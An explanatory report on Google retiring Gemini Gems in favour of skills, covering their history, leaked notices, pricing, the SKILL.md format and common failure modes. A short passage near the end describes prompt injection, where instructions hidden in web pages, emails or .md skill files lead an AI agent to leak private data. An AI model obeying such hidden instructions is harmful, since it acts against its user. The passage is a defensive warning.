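# Google's replacement of Gemini Gems with skills

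## What Gems are and what people used them for

Gems are saved, customised versions of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. A user writes a set of instructions once, names the Gem, optionally attaches documents, and reopens it whenever the same kind of task comes up. Google released Gems to paying customers in August 2024 and to free accounts in March 2025. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that skills, another form of reusable instructions, would replace Gems (Tokuno, 2026, *Let skills in Gemini tackle your most repetitive tasks*). On personal accounts, which are not managed by an employer or school, Gems became read-only on 17 November, and Google will remove them on 17 December 2026 (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire*). Companies and schools keep theirs into 2027.

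Gems are built on the Gemini app, Google's general-purpose assistant for the web and phones. Users type or speak a request, sometimes adding a file or photograph, and Gemini answers. By 11 August 2026 the app had more than a billion monthly users, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put the figure at 400 million at the time of the company's 2025 developer conference.

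### What a Gem adds to an ordinary chat

A Gem has a name, standing instructions and, optionally, knowledge files, which are documents for Gemini to consult. Google's help page *Use Gems in Gemini Apps* describes how to make one. On the web, the user clicked "Explore Gems" and then "New Gem", typed a name and instructions, added any files under "Knowledge" and saved. Only the name was required. Users could also type a few words and have Gemini expand them into fuller instructions, then test the Gem in a preview panel before saving it.

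To use the Gem afterwards, its owner selected it from the list and typed a request into the Gem's own chat. The instructions applied only in that chat.

For the instructions themselves, Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* recommends covering up to four things: a persona (the role Gemini should play), a task, some context and a format for the answer. An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose the person who edits a small museum's newsletter makes a Gem called "Newsletter editor", attaches the museum's style guide as a Google Doc, and writes:

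> You are the copy editor of a small museum's newsletter. Correct the spelling and grammar of any text I paste in, and split every sentence longer than 25 words. Our readers are mostly retired members who know the collection well, so don't explain it to them. Use British spelling and no exclamation marks. Give me the corrected text first, then a list of your changes with a reason for each.

From then on the editor opens the Gem, pastes in a draft and presses the button. The draft is the whole request.

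If the editor pastes the same draft into an ordinary Gemini chat with the words "please edit this", Gemini will correct the grammar, but without instructions about the 25-word rule, the retired members or the exclamation marks. It may well add an explanation of the collection that readers don't need because they have been visiting it for thirty years. To get the Gem's result, the editor has to paste in the whole paragraph of instructions and attach the style guide again every month.

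Keeping the style guide in a Google Doc also saves a little work, because Gemini reads the latest version of a Google Doc or Sheet attached to a Gem. A new rule about dates takes effect as soon as somebody adds it to the guide. If the guide were a file uploaded from a computer, the owner would have to upload it again after each change.

A Gem does little more than save typing and keep answers consistent. Popular Science's *How to create custom AI chatbots in Google Gemini* said that Gems do nothing Gemini cannot already do, but are more specific. Google calls Gems "AI experts" and has described one as "trained" on a company's brand voice, but no training takes place in the ordinary technical sense. Someone writes instructions and attaches files, and the same Gemini model as before reads them. Anyone about to lose a Gem can therefore move most of what made it useful somewhere else, because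 it is text.

### The ready-made Gems

Google also supplied its own "premade" Gems. Google's *New in Gemini* describes the five that came with the launch: Learning coach, Brainstormer, Career guide, Writing editor and Coding partner. By March 2025 there were others for office use. In *Google is doing 'Gemini Drops' with new Productivity Planner Gem, more*, Li later reported a planner that drew on the user's email and calendar.

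| Ready-made Gem | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Learning coach | Breaking a difficult subject into easier pieces, with practice activities |
| Brainstormer | Ideas for parties, presents, stories and so on |
| Career guide | Plans for building skills and reaching career goals |
| Writing editor | Feedback on grammar, spelling and structure |
| Coding partner | Writing, fixing and understanding code |
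| Sales pitch ideator | Material for sales pitches |
| Copy creator | Marketing copy that suits a brand |
| Sentiment analyzer | Finding trends in customer feedback |
| Productivity planner | Scheduling tasks and summarising work from Gmail, Calendar and Drive |
| Chess champ | Chess, as an experiment on the web only |

Google published example instructions for three of these in ordinary English. Brainstormer should ask about interests or budget before suggesting anything, then offer at least three numbered ideas. Coding partner should discuss only code, and if the user strays, it should apologise and steer the conversation back. Writing editor should assume a high-school level of writing and explain every correction.

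Users could copy most of the ready-made Gems and edit the copy. In the same guide, Google suggested customizing the Writing editor Gem by adding a published style, such as AP (the Associated Press's rules for journalists) or MLA (common in American universities). Copying a Gem was probably the easiest way for many people to make their own, since the hard part of the writing was already done.

### From a paid extra to a shared tool

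Google previewed Gems at its developer conference in May 2024 and released them on 28 August. At first, only paying customers could use them, either individuals with Gemini Advanced, as the paid version was then called, or organisations with a Gemini Business or Enterprise subscription. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* presented them as Google's answer to GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had introduced in late 2023.

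These organisations use Google Workspace, the suite of Gmail, Docs, Drive and other apps that an employer or school runs through an administrator. On the same day in August, Google opened Gems to Workspace customers who had bought one of four Gemini add-ons, two of them for education (Google, 2024). Administrators could not turn Gems on or off separately. By 15 October, Gems worked in every language that Gemini supported.

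In the first version, users could upload a document during a conversation with a Gem but could not store it in the Gem as a knowledge file. Google (2024) added this option for Workspace customers with the add-ons on 12 November 2024, starting in English. The uses it suggested were much more like office work than the launch examples, and included writing on-brand copy from a style guide, drafting customer-service replies from a handbook, troubleshooting with a product manual, and helping teachers plan lessons to education standards.

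Google began offering Gems to free accounts on 13 March 2025. Citron (2025), in *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost*, wrote that Gems were "starting to roll out for everyone at no cost", with a footnote restricting them to people aged 18 and over. Google later lowered the age for personal accounts to 13, or the applicable age in the user's country. Free users could open their Gems on a phone but had to create them on the web, as 9to5Google noted. The same day, according to Google's *Deep Research and Gems in the Gemini app are now available* (2025), Gems also reached the cheaper Workspace editions, the nonprofit editions and the basic edition for schools. From then on, people who built Gems could reasonably think of them as a free feature, so the first hints of a subscriber-only replacement caused worry.

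On 2 July 2025, Google added Gems to the side panel of Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Drive, where Gemini answers questions about the open document or message (Google, 2025). The museum's editor could open "Newsletter editor" next to the draft without copying anything into another window. The announcement was for Workspace customers, but Li reports in *Gemini Gems are coming to the Gmail, Drive, and Docs side panel* that the feature also appeared on a personal account enrolled in Workspace Labs, Google's programme for trying out new features.

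Google added sharing on 18 September 2025. A Gem's owner could let other people use it, edit it or make their own copy, much as with a file in Google Drive, where shared Gems are stored. *Introducing Gems sharing in the Gemini app, including admin controls* gives the example of a marketing lead who builds a "Brand Persona" Gem and shares it with the whole department. This time, administrators could turn sharing on or off. For private users, *You can now share your custom Gems in the Gemini app* suggests a holiday guide for the family or a meal planner for a friend.

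Google made its last big addition to Gems on 22 April 2026, five months before it announced that it would remove them. It connected Gems to Workspace Studio, a tool for building automated sequences, called flows, without writing code (Google, 2026). Outwood's *Digital updates* (2026), an education-technology bulletin, gives the example of a flow that watches a Google Form, summarises each new response and drafts a reply. After the change, such a flow could include a step that sent a prompt to a Gem.

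Each of these additions made a Gem harder to give up. In 2024 a Gem was a paragraph of text that its owner could have kept in a notes file. By spring 2026 it might hold a dozen documents, serve a whole department and run as a step in an automated process that its author no longer thought about.

### What people did with them

Google appears never to have published the number of people who used Gems. Its August 2026 announcement of Gemini's billion users described some of their habits (63% of users talk to Gemini aloud, and 38% of school requests come with an attachment) but didn't mention Gems. Pathak (2026), in *Google just replaced Gemini Gems with Skills*, called them "trivially easy to forget", but this is one journalist's judgement.

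More information is available about the kinds of use, although nearly all of it comes from Google, and most of it suggests uses rather than documenting them. The best first-hand account is *5 tips on getting started with Gems, your custom AI experts* (McHugh-Johnson, 2024), an interview with Deven Tokuno, then the product lead for Gems. Tokuno also wrote the September 2026 post announcing their replacement. One member of her team tended to write run-on sentences and had made a Gem to break them up with one click, without retyping the request each time. Tokuno had one Gem for simplifying emails and another for advice on documents. At home she used a "Fridge forager", which proposed dinners from whatever was in the fridge, and a "Reading buddy" for choosing books. She had also heard of people rehearsing difficult conversations with a Gem before having them with a friend or colleague.

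Google's examples of Gems handle small, repeated jobs with a few fixed preferences. Google suggested a Gem that plans workouts around a person's physical limitations, and another that accounts for how much light a garden gets. Google's *Build personalized AI experts for fitness, health, coding, studying, or anything* describes a travel planner whose saved preferences allow layovers but not overnight flights. *AI PROFESSIONAL*, Google's training material on AI at work, describes a sales employee who has to send a summary every week. The employee's Gem takes the raw data, picks out certain metrics and returns three bullet points in the same format each time.

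Other Gems play a role. Tokuno mentioned one that acts as a new employee with lots of questions, so that managers can practise training people, and Google's business examples include one that reads a message as a chief executive might and looks for its weak points. The separate chat suited these Gems because the role had to last for the whole conversation. But it was mostly a nuisance for editing and summarising, because the work was already open in another chat and the user had to leave it, find the Gem and start again. Pathak blamed this isolation for the failure of Gems to catch on.

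### Skills, Gemini Spark and the paid plans

A skill is a saved set of instructions that Gemini can apply in any chat, either when the user calls it by name or automatically when it seems relevant. Before skills came to ordinary chats, they were part of Gemini Spark, an agent in Google's Gemini that carries out multi-step tasks. Spark can, for instance, clear newsletters out of an inbox or assemble a news digest every morning. When Google announced Spark, Windows Report's *Google Expands Gemini App With Daily Brief, AI Automation, and More* explained that it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed.

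Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes a skill as how a job is done, a task as what the user wants, and a schedule as when it should happen. In Google's example, Spark uses two skills at once, one for booking travel and one for writing emails, to change a hotel room and send the confirmation.

Google's AI subscriptions for individuals are Google AI Plus, Pro and Ultra, with usage limits increasing in that order. Workspace customers pay through their organisation instead. In August 2026, Google's help page for Spark still warned Ultra subscribers that they would lose access to Spark and their skills if they cancelled or downgraded.

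## Judging the August reports: was the replacement real, and would it cost money?

Google did replace Gems with skills, but it also opened skills to free accounts, so an adult with Gems in a personal account does not have to pay to continue. News had spread on 10 August 2026 that Google was preparing to retire Gems and direct their owners to skills. It looked as if a free feature was about to become a paid one, because people with free accounts could use Gems, while skills were then part of Spark, which only subscribers had.

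### The hidden notice

The first signs of wider access to skills came in spring. On 10 April, TestingCatalog, a website that looks for unreleased features in AI products, reported evidence that the consumer version of Gemini would get skills next (*Google prepares broader rollout of Skills for Gemini and AI Studio*, 2026). There had been earlier signs of skills in Gemini for Enterprise, Google's version for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of Google's main competitors, already had skills.

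In August, TestingCatalog found a notice in the Gemini web app that Google had not yet published. Gangwar (2026) described it on 10 August in *Google could kill this useful and free Gemini feature*, written for Android Authority, a news site about Android and Google's services. According to the notice, Google would retire Gems on 20 October, and users should save the contents of their Gems or recreate them as skills. The notice did not mention Google converting them itself. Gangwar asked Google for comment and published without a reply.

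Gangwar thought that either free users would lose a useful tool to a paywall or Google would open skills to everyone before switching Gems off. Google may also not have decided to retire Gems at all.

The French technology site Clubic covered the story the same afternoon. In the headline of *Google pourrait retirer cette fonction gratuite de Gemini*, Gouin-Peyrot (2026) asked whether Google would replace a free function with a paid one. A day later KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, warned that the impact could be enormous if Google moved a free feature into a paid product that was unavailable in many countries. It advised users to back up their Gems, and managers to find out how many Gems their staff had and which work depended on them. This was sensible advice whatever Google decided, since copying a paragraph of instructions takes a minute.

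### What a hidden notice can show

The notice sat behind a feature flag, a hidden switch in software that turns an unreleased feature on or off. Companies often ship a new feature's code with the switch off, well before they want anyone to see it. They can later turn the feature on for their own staff, a small share of users, or everyone, without issuing a new version. An outsider who finds the switch can sometimes flip it on their own computer to see the feature, which is how TestingCatalog got the notice to appear.

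The text was good evidence that somebody at Google was working on the plan, because it included a date, an instruction and a named successor to Gems, and people rarely write anything so specific for no reason. But a company can prepare a message before it has decided, or prepare one for each of several plans, and then delete it without anyone outside knowing. The text was weaker evidence for the date than for the plan, because Google could change the date by editing one line.

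The notice was hardly evidence about price, because it contained no terms for using skills. Reporters inferred that users would have to pay by combining the plan for October with the fact that skills required a subscription in August. Google had ten weeks to change that requirement before the planned replacement.

There was also a small hint that free users would get access to skills. If Google meant to show the notice to everyone with a Gem, it would have been telling free users to recreate their Gems in a feature they couldn't open, which would be odd unless it planned to let them in first. But nobody outside the company could tell whether the notice was meant for everyone or only for subscribers, with a different message for the rest.

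### Why people expected to pay

The worry was still reasonable, given who could use Spark that summer. Google widened access on 24 July, when AI Pro subscribers in the United States and AI Ultra subscribers in most of the world began to receive it, according to Sharma (2026) in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*. Google left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Nigeria and the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

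Begeek's *Gemini Spark sort de l’ombre, mais pas pour tout le monde* (2026) gave the prices a day later. AI Pro cost $20 a month in the United States, and AI Ultra cost between $100 and $200.

With a free account in the United States, the museum editor from the earlier example would have had to pay $240 a year to use the same instructions as a skill. In a country where only Ultra subscribers had Spark, the editor would have had to pay at least $1,200 a year, according to Begeek's figures. In Britain, the editor could not have bought access.

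The August reports raised the possibility that Europeans would lose the feature altogether. French users had just experienced a milder version of this. On 2 August, *Gemini Spark* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that Google's agent was now available in 160 countries, but not in France. Five weeks later, *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Spark was still blocked across the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, with no reason given.

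*Trickle-down effect* (Payne, 2025) reported that Gems had also started as a paid feature before reaching free users. That gave free users some reason to hope that skills would become free too, but no indication of when. They had lost nothing while waiting for Gems in 2024, but this time they faced a deadline, and if skills became free only after it, their Gems would already be gone.

### How the wording changed

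Android Authority followed Google's text through the next few versions of the Google app for Android. It used APK teardowns, which involve unpacking an APK, the type of file in which Android apps are distributed, and reading the text inside, including messages that the app does not yet display. *Worried about losing Gemini Gems?* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported the results on 9 September. The table compares them with the August notice and what Google later made public.

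| Reported | Where the text was | When Gems would end | What would happen to existing Gems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Hidden notice in the Gemini web app | 20 October | Owners save them or recreate them as skills |
| 9 September | Google app, version 17.55.8 (hidden) | 17 November | Owners save them or recreate them as skills |
| 9 September | Google app, version 17.56.14 (hidden) | 17 November, with no new Gems or edits from 13 October | Google converts them automatically |
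| 27 September | Banner visible to users | From 17 November | Google converts them automatically |
| 29 September | Google's support page | November for personal accounts, 2027 for organisations | Google converts them automatically |
| 17 November | Google's update on the day | Read-only at once, removed on 17 December (personal accounts) | Google converts them into draft skills for their owners to review |

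The second version differed from the first only in its date. In the third, Google had taken over the work of moving Gems, which mattered much more to anyone who had a lot of them. A teacher with thirty Gems would have needed an afternoon or two to rebuild them by hand.

The September finds also made the replacement more believable. The message was now in the Android app as well as the web app, and Google had revised it twice within a few weeks, which it probably would not have done with an abandoned draft. But Siddiqui warned that features found in unfinished code may never reach the public, and noted that Google had not yet announced plans to retire Gems. There was nothing new about payment, and Siddiqui concluded, as Gangwar had in August, that many users would face a paywall unless Google opened skills to free accounts.

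The doubt about the replacement ended on Sunday 27 September, when *Gemini app replacing Gems with skills in November* (Li, 2026) reported a banner at the top of the Gems manager, the page where users keep their Gems. The banner read "Gems will become skills starting Nov 17, 2026", and users could see it without turning on a hidden switch. Google promised that people could keep using each Gem until it migrated.

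It remained unclear for another two days whether skills would require payment. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is officially killing Gemini Gems*, tried the banner's "Learn More" button on 28 September, but it led to a support page that did not exist. Seven weeks after the first reports, free users knew that Google would turn their Gems into skills, but not whether they would be able to open those skills.

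### Free accounts get skills

The missing page was live by the next day. *Gemini Skills are expanding to free accounts* (Gangwar, 2026) reported on 29 September that Google had dropped the AI Pro or Ultra requirement and was opening skills to adults with personal accounts. Gangwar's own free account still showed Gems and no skills, probably because Google was releasing the feature in stages.

Google formally announced the change on 30 September, in Tokuno's post and a second one for Workspace customers. Li (2026) reported in *Google details Gems to skills migration, including free access* that skills had moved from Spark into ordinary Gemini chat. McNeal (2026), in *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills*, confirmed from the Workspace post that skills would be available to all Workspace customers and to personal accounts. Google expected to finish the release in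 the Gemini app by mid-November, so a free user who couldn't find skills in early October had probably looked too soon.

In August, people needed Spark to use skills, and Google did not offer Spark in Europe. Letting people use skills in any chat removed that requirement, which also solved most of the problem for Europeans. Neither Gangwar nor McNeal mentions any country where personal accounts cannot have skills.

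However, Gangwar reported that skills were limited to people aged 18 or over, whereas Google had opened Gems to teenagers. Under those rules, a 15-year-old who has made a Gem for revising chemistry cannot replace it with a skill, even with a subscription. Google may relax the limit in time, as it did with Gems.

### What still costs money

Spark's name and price have both changed since August. In mid-October, Google began merging the agent into the main Gemini chat (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*). It is now called Tasks, and users reach it by switching from "Chat" to "Task" above the text box.

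On 17 November, the day Gems became read-only on personal accounts, Google stopped charging for Tasks in six countries. Google announced the change in *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026), along with some new features that would start in the United States. *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026) reported that Tasks could now call businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases for the user, and that people could send it jobs by text message or email.

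The six countries were Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported on 3 December that Google had added 184 more markets at the start of the month. Woodward credited the expansion to new Gemini models.

So free users in most of the world can now have both skills and the agent they came from, and nobody needs to subscribe just to keep the instructions from a Gem. Google still charges for higher usage limits. *Gemini Tasks Is Now Free in 190 Countries* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that some of what Tasks can do also requires AI Pro. The most recent prices available, from Begeek in July, are $20 a month for AI Pro in the United States and $100 to $200 for AI Ultra. These are more than four months old and prices differ between countries, so they are worth checking before subscribing.

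Tasks is still unavailable in Europe. Kowalski lists both the UK and the EU as excluded. Woodward has written that Google is "hoping to enable it for Europe next", but gave no date. Simons suggests that European privacy rules are the obstacle, which is plausible, but Google has not given that explanation. Google left Nigeria out in July, and Simons does not say whether it is among the 184 new markets.

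For users in Europe, the practical difference is fairly small if the old Gem worked as an editor, tutor or planner, because those jobs happen in a chat anyway. It matters more to someone who hoped to combine a skill with Tasks, for example to have Gemini apply the museum's style guide while preparing and sending the newsletter.

### Why Google made the change

Google's stated reason for the change, given in Tokuno's announcement, is that skills are an easier way to automate repetitive tasks. Users can call a skill from the main prompt box. McNeal adds that they can use several in one request, such as one for writing a weekly newsletter and another for the company's brand guidelines.

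These are good reasons to offer skills. They explain less well why Google removed Gems, since it could have kept both, as it will for some months in companies and schools. Several commentators, all outside Google, have offered other explanations.

Keene (2026), an educator and chief executive, writes in *The Skill Shift* that the decision at first made no sense to her as an educator. She then reflected that Google and Microsoft put business customers and productivity first, and that she had moved from Gems to skills in her own work without noticing. Google may well have seen it that way, but one person's habits are weak evidence of a company's motives.

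Others focused on the product. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google outlines timeline to phase out Gemini Gems in favor of Skills*, called skills a "far less annoying alternative", which fits Pathak's complaint about having to leave a chat to use a Gem. In September, before the announcement, Siddiqui had noted that Gems mostly respond when someone messages them, while Spark could also use skills in work it did on its own. Instructions confined to a separate chat are of little use if Google wants Gemini to carry out whole jobs. Competition may also have contributed, since Anthropic and OpenAI had skills first.

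Google made skills free, and seven weeks later it made most of Spark free too. This fits badly with the motive readers were most likely to suspect in August, which was selling subscriptions. Gangwar was relieved that the company had not attempted a "cash grab". Google may originally have meant to keep skills for subscribers and changed its mind after the August reports. The hidden notice is consistent with that, but equally consistent with a plan for free access that Google had not yet announced.

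### The August claims against what happened

The central claim, that skills would replace Gems, was correct. TestingCatalog had it seven weeks before Google told its users.

The date in Google's notice was wrong, although it may have been right when Google wrote it. On 20 October, people could still edit the Gems on their personal accounts. Those Gems became read-only four weeks later, and their removal is due more than eight weeks after the date in the notice. Siddiqui found a freeze on editing from 13 October in the app's code, but that did not happen on personal accounts either. McNeal's timetable has Gems moving to the settings panel on 17 November with editing still allowed. That entry appears to describe accounts run by organisations, since it comes from Google's post for Workspace customers.

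Most people will not have to recreate their Gems by hand. Google carries over the instructions and the knowledge files that skills support, as Siddiqui reported on 17 November. Some files will not transfer, and their owners need to save them, so part of the advice in the original notice was still worth following.

Gangwar and Gouin-Peyrot both raised the possibility that users would have to pay, but neither claimed that they would. Gangwar's article also included the possibility that Google would open skills to everyone before it ended Gems, which is what happened. Its full headline was less careful, describing a free feature that Google could kill "in favor of a paid one". Someone who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that it was time to subscribe, which would have wasted $20 a month for an adult who only wanted to keep using a Gem's instructions.

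## How a skill works and how it differs from a Gem

A skill brings saved instructions into whatever chat the user already has open, whereas a Gem kept its instructions in a chat of its own. The museum editor's paragraph about 25-word sentences and British spelling, for example, would work as a skill without changes. But a skill also needs a good description, because Gemini may have to select the skill automatically.

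### Writing a skill

The quickest way to make a skill is to ask for one. Pathak asked for a proofreading skill in an ordinary chat, and Gemini wrote instructions more detailed than the request and named the skill "draft-proofreader". Pathak wanted it to find mistakes and still corrects them by hand, because an AI model may introduce new typos when fixing old ones.

People who want to control the wording can fill in a form, which Pathak found in October under Settings, then Skills, then Create Manually. It has fields for a name, a description and the instructions. The name can contain hyphens but no spaces, so the "Newsletter editor" Gem would become "newsletter-editor". On 21 October Google began adding another route to skills, a Customize menu on the left of the Gemini screen. In *Gemini is getting a new place to manage apps and skills*, Kerns (2026) describes a tab there for skills, including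 some ready-made ones, and another for connecting outside apps.

Gemini can also write a skill from work it has just finished. Learn Prompting's *Gemini Can Now Work While Your Laptop Is Off* (2026) gives the example of a quarterly report made with Spark. Once the user is happy with the report, Spark writes a guide to how it was made, and the user saves the guide as a skill for next quarter. This suits jobs where people discover what they want only by correcting several attempts. With a Gem, the owner would have had to reread the chat and add each correction to the instructions.

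That method doesn't work in Gemini Enterprise, the company version. Gemini can draft a skill there from a request, but it doesn't use the earlier conversation or connected apps, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*. An employee who has worked out how to produce a report in a conversation therefore has to explain the process again to turn it into a skill.

The last option is to upload an existing skill file. Gemini Enterprise accepts these files, and in a tutorial on Spark, Su recommends sharing a skill with a teammate the same way, by downloading the file from the Skills tab and having the teammate upload it.

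Gemini uses a skill's description to work out whether the skill fits a request. A Gem's owner picked it from a list, so its name only had to make sense to that person. Learn Prompting quotes Google's advice to "focus on what the skill does, not what it is" when naming a skill, and to list specific situations in which Gemini should use it.

### Calling a skill, or leaving the choice to Gemini

To use a skill, the user types a slash in the ordinary text box, picks the skill from a list and adds the material to work on, without having to find and open a Gem first. Gemini Enterprise also accepts the @ sign, which opens a menu that includes more than skills, while the slash menu shows only skills. The user can also ask for the skill in a sentence.

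The skill can work on what is already in the chat. Suppose the museum's editor has spent twenty minutes with Gemini turning a curator's notes into an article about a borrowed painting. Typing "/newsletter-editor" gets the article edited in the same chat. With the Gem, the editor would have copied the article into another chat without the curator's notes. If the article had the wrong date for the painting, Gemini would not have had the notes to check it against.

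Gemini may also apply a skill that nobody has called. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes this for Spark, and Google Cloud describes it for Gemini Enterprise, where a new skill is on by default, though its owner can turn it off. A Gem did nothing until someone opened it. With automatic selection, people don't have to remember which skills they have saved, but Gemini can choose badly.

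Skills are less suited than Gems to playing a role, because a Gem's instructions covered the whole chat. A skill starts when someone calls it, and Google Cloud describes skills as help with specific tasks, which is different from staying in character through a long conversation. Gemini may well keep the role going, since the skill's instructions are now part of the conversation, but it is worth testing this before relying on it. Starting a new chat with the skill comes closest to using a Gem. Gemini Enterprise has a "New chat" command for this beside each skill, and in the Gemini app the user can open a new chat and call the skill in the first message.

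### Using several at once

Pathak describes chaining three skills in one chat. The first researches a topic, the second turns the results into a digest in the user's own style, and the third emails the digest to colleagues or puts it in a Google Doc. Three Gems could have done much of the same work, but in three separate chats, with the user copying text between them.

Skills can also work together on the same text. Google, for example, pairs a newsletter skill with a brand-guidelines skill. The details that follow are invented, except for the brand rules, which come from a sample skill in Google Cloud's guide.

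The newsletter skill deals with structure. It puts the most important item first, keeps each item under 60 words and ends with a list of dates. The brand skill deals with language: clear and active sentences, no jargon, no unverified claims, and terms that match the style guide. The user calls both and pastes in the week's notes, one of which reads:

> We're leveraging our best-in-class visitor platform to roll out late openings on Thursdays from 7 January.

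With the newsletter skill alone, Gemini might put this item first and add the date to the list at the end, but it could keep "best-in-class", since nothing in that skill forbids it. With the brand skill alone, Gemini would improve the sentence but might leave the notes in the order they arrived. With both, the newsletter could open with "The museum will stay open late on Thursdays from 7 January", and the date would appear again at the end.

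Keeping brand rules in a separate skill is most useful to people who write several kinds of text. A company with separate Gems for newsletters, press releases and job advertisements needed the rules in all three, and had to edit each Gem when a rule changed, unless they all drew on one Google Doc. With a brand skill, the company edits the rules in one place.

### The file behind a skill

In Gemini Enterprise, every skill contains a text file named SKILL.md. The ending stands for Markdown, a way of marking headings and lists with ordinary keyboard characters. The file opens with a short block of labelled fields, and the instructions follow. The museum editor's skill might look like this:

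```
---
name: newsletter-editor
description: Edits items for the museum members' newsletter.
  Use when asked to edit, shorten or proofread a newsletter
  item. Do not use for press releases or exhibition labels.
---
Correct the spelling and grammar of the text.
Split every sentence longer than 25 words.
Use British spelling and no exclamation marks.
Give the corrected text first, then list the changes
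with a reason for each.
```

A skill must have a name and a description. Google Cloud limits the name to 64 characters, which must be lower-case letters, numbers or hyphens, and the description to 1,024 characters. The instructions can run to 500,000 characters, or roughly 80,000 words. An upload that exceeds any of these limits fails.

A skill can also include other files, in three optional folders. One holds scripts, which are small Python or Bash programs. Another holds reference material that Gemini consults when needed, and the third holds templates or images for the finished work. The museum's skill could keep the style guide in the reference folder and the newsletter's layout among the templates. A script could count the words in each sentence, which a program does more reliably than a language model. The form in Gemini Enterprise produces only a SKILL.md file, so anyone who wants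 to add scripts or other files has to build the folder themselves, compress it into a ZIP file and upload it.

### Where the format came from, and whether the Gemini app uses it

Anthropic developed the skill format for its own assistant, Claude, and in December 2025 released it as an open standard that other companies can use in their products. In *Agent Skills*, Willison (2025) remarked that the whole specification takes a few minutes to read and is "quite heavily under-specified".

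Google Cloud states that it built Gemini Enterprise's skills on the open standard. Google's tools for programmers also use it, including Antigravity and Gemini CLI, which both read SKILL.md files (*Skills Made Easy with Google Antigravity and Gemini CLI*). According to Google Cloud's *Agent skills*, the same skills work in two programming tools from other companies, Anthropic's Claude Code and the code editor Cursor.

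The evidence for the consumer app is less direct. Learn Prompting reports that people can share one skill between Spark and Claude, which would be hard to explain if the two used different formats. Su's method of downloading a skill and uploading it elsewhere shows that a consumer skill can exist as a file. Pathak's form has the two fields that the standard requires, plus instructions, and the same rule about hyphens. Skills in the Gemini app therefore very likely use SKILL.md too, though Google has said so explicitly only for the company version.

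Because the specification is so short, two products can both follow the standard and still treat a skill's extra files differently. This matters little for most people, whose skill is a page of text that they can copy anywhere. Someone who downloads an elaborate skill from the internet has more reason to be careful. Gemini Enterprise, for example, can only run scripts written in Python or Bash. A downloaded skill's instructions will probably work in the Gemini app, but its scripts need testing.

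Skills also pose a security risk. Google warns Spark users about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make an AI system do something its user didn't ask for, such as publishing private information. Google lists .md files among the possible hiding places. A plain SKILL.md is worth reading before uploading, which anyone can do, but checking a script takes someone who understands the code.

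### What Gemini reads, and when

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The conversation takes up some of it, and so do any instructions. Agent Skills, the standard's website, sets out a three-stage method for saving space:

1. At the start, the system loads only the name and description of each skill.
2. When a request matches a description, it reads that skill's full instructions.
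3. It then follows them, opening any extra files or running any scripts as needed.

Anthropic describes the same process for Claude, and Learn Prompting describes the first two stages for Spark.

Suppose someone has ten skills, each with a 100-word description and 800 words of instructions, and uses two of them in a chat. Gemini reads all ten descriptions but only two sets of instructions:

10 × 100 + 2 × 800 = 2,600 words

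If it loaded everything at the start, it would read:

10 × (100 + 800) = 9,000 words

The method saves 6,400 words, or about 71%. The saving shrinks with each additional skill the person uses and disappears when they use all ten.

The descriptions take up space on every call to the model, even when nobody uses the skills, according to an account of a conference talk by the developer Philipp Schmid (AI Engineer, 2026). Schmid gave the example of a description of 100 to 200 tokens, the word fragments used to measure text for models. This matters little with three skills, but someone with eighty should probably switch off the ones they no longer use, if their version of Gemini allows it.

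A Gem would have used less space. If its instructions were also 800 words long, its chat would have contained those 800 words and nothing about the owner's nine other Gems. A chat with ten skills, one of them in use, contains 1,800 words. The extra thousand make all ten skills available and let Gemini choose between them.

Gemini makes that choice from the descriptions alone. It hasn't yet read the 800 words of instructions, so their quality doesn't affect the choice.

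### What can go wrong

The best-documented fault is a description so vague that Gemini never uses the skill. Learn Prompting warns about this in Spark, and Schmid, in *8 Tips for Writing Agent Skills*, makes the same point about skills in general. His example of a bad description is "Helps with documents". His improved version names the file type and the tasks, such as tracked changes and comments. Schmid has seen 50% improvements from rewriting the description alone.

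This fault is easy to miss because Gemini still gives an answer, the same one an ordinary chat would have given. The museum's editor would notice that a 40-word sentence had survived, or that the list of changes was missing. The simplest test is to call the skill by name and send the same request again. If the result is now right, the description needs work; if it is still wrong, the instructions do.

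A description can also be too broad. Schmid warns that a skill with such a description "fires on every request". If the museum's skill were described as "Improves writing", the editor might ask for help with a letter to the bank and get back short sentences, British spelling and a numbered list explaining each edit.

Gemini could also choose the wrong skill when two have similar descriptions. This is a fairly safe inference from the design, since Gemini has only the descriptions to go on. If the museum had one skill for newsletters and another for press releases, both described as "Edits museum texts", Gemini would have no good way to choose between them. It could then apply the press release rules to a members' newsletter and put a contact for journalists at the bottom. Spark shows which skills it used for a task, so its users can check. Users can avoid the problem by adding what each skill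 is not for, as in the museum's example file, or by calling the right skill with a slash.

The design also allows skills to conflict. For example, the newsletter skill might ask for a cheerful sign-off with an exclamation mark while the brand skill bans exclamation marks. Google Cloud's guide has no rule for which skill takes precedence. Gemini might follow one skill this week and the other next week, or obey the ban everywhere except the last line. An intermittent inconsistency suggests a conflict if nobody has edited either skill. Adding a sentence to the newsletter skill should usually fix it: "If these instructions conflict with the brand guidelines, follow the brand guidelines." A Gem could also contain contradictory rules, but its owner was more likely to notice them because they were in the same set of instructions.

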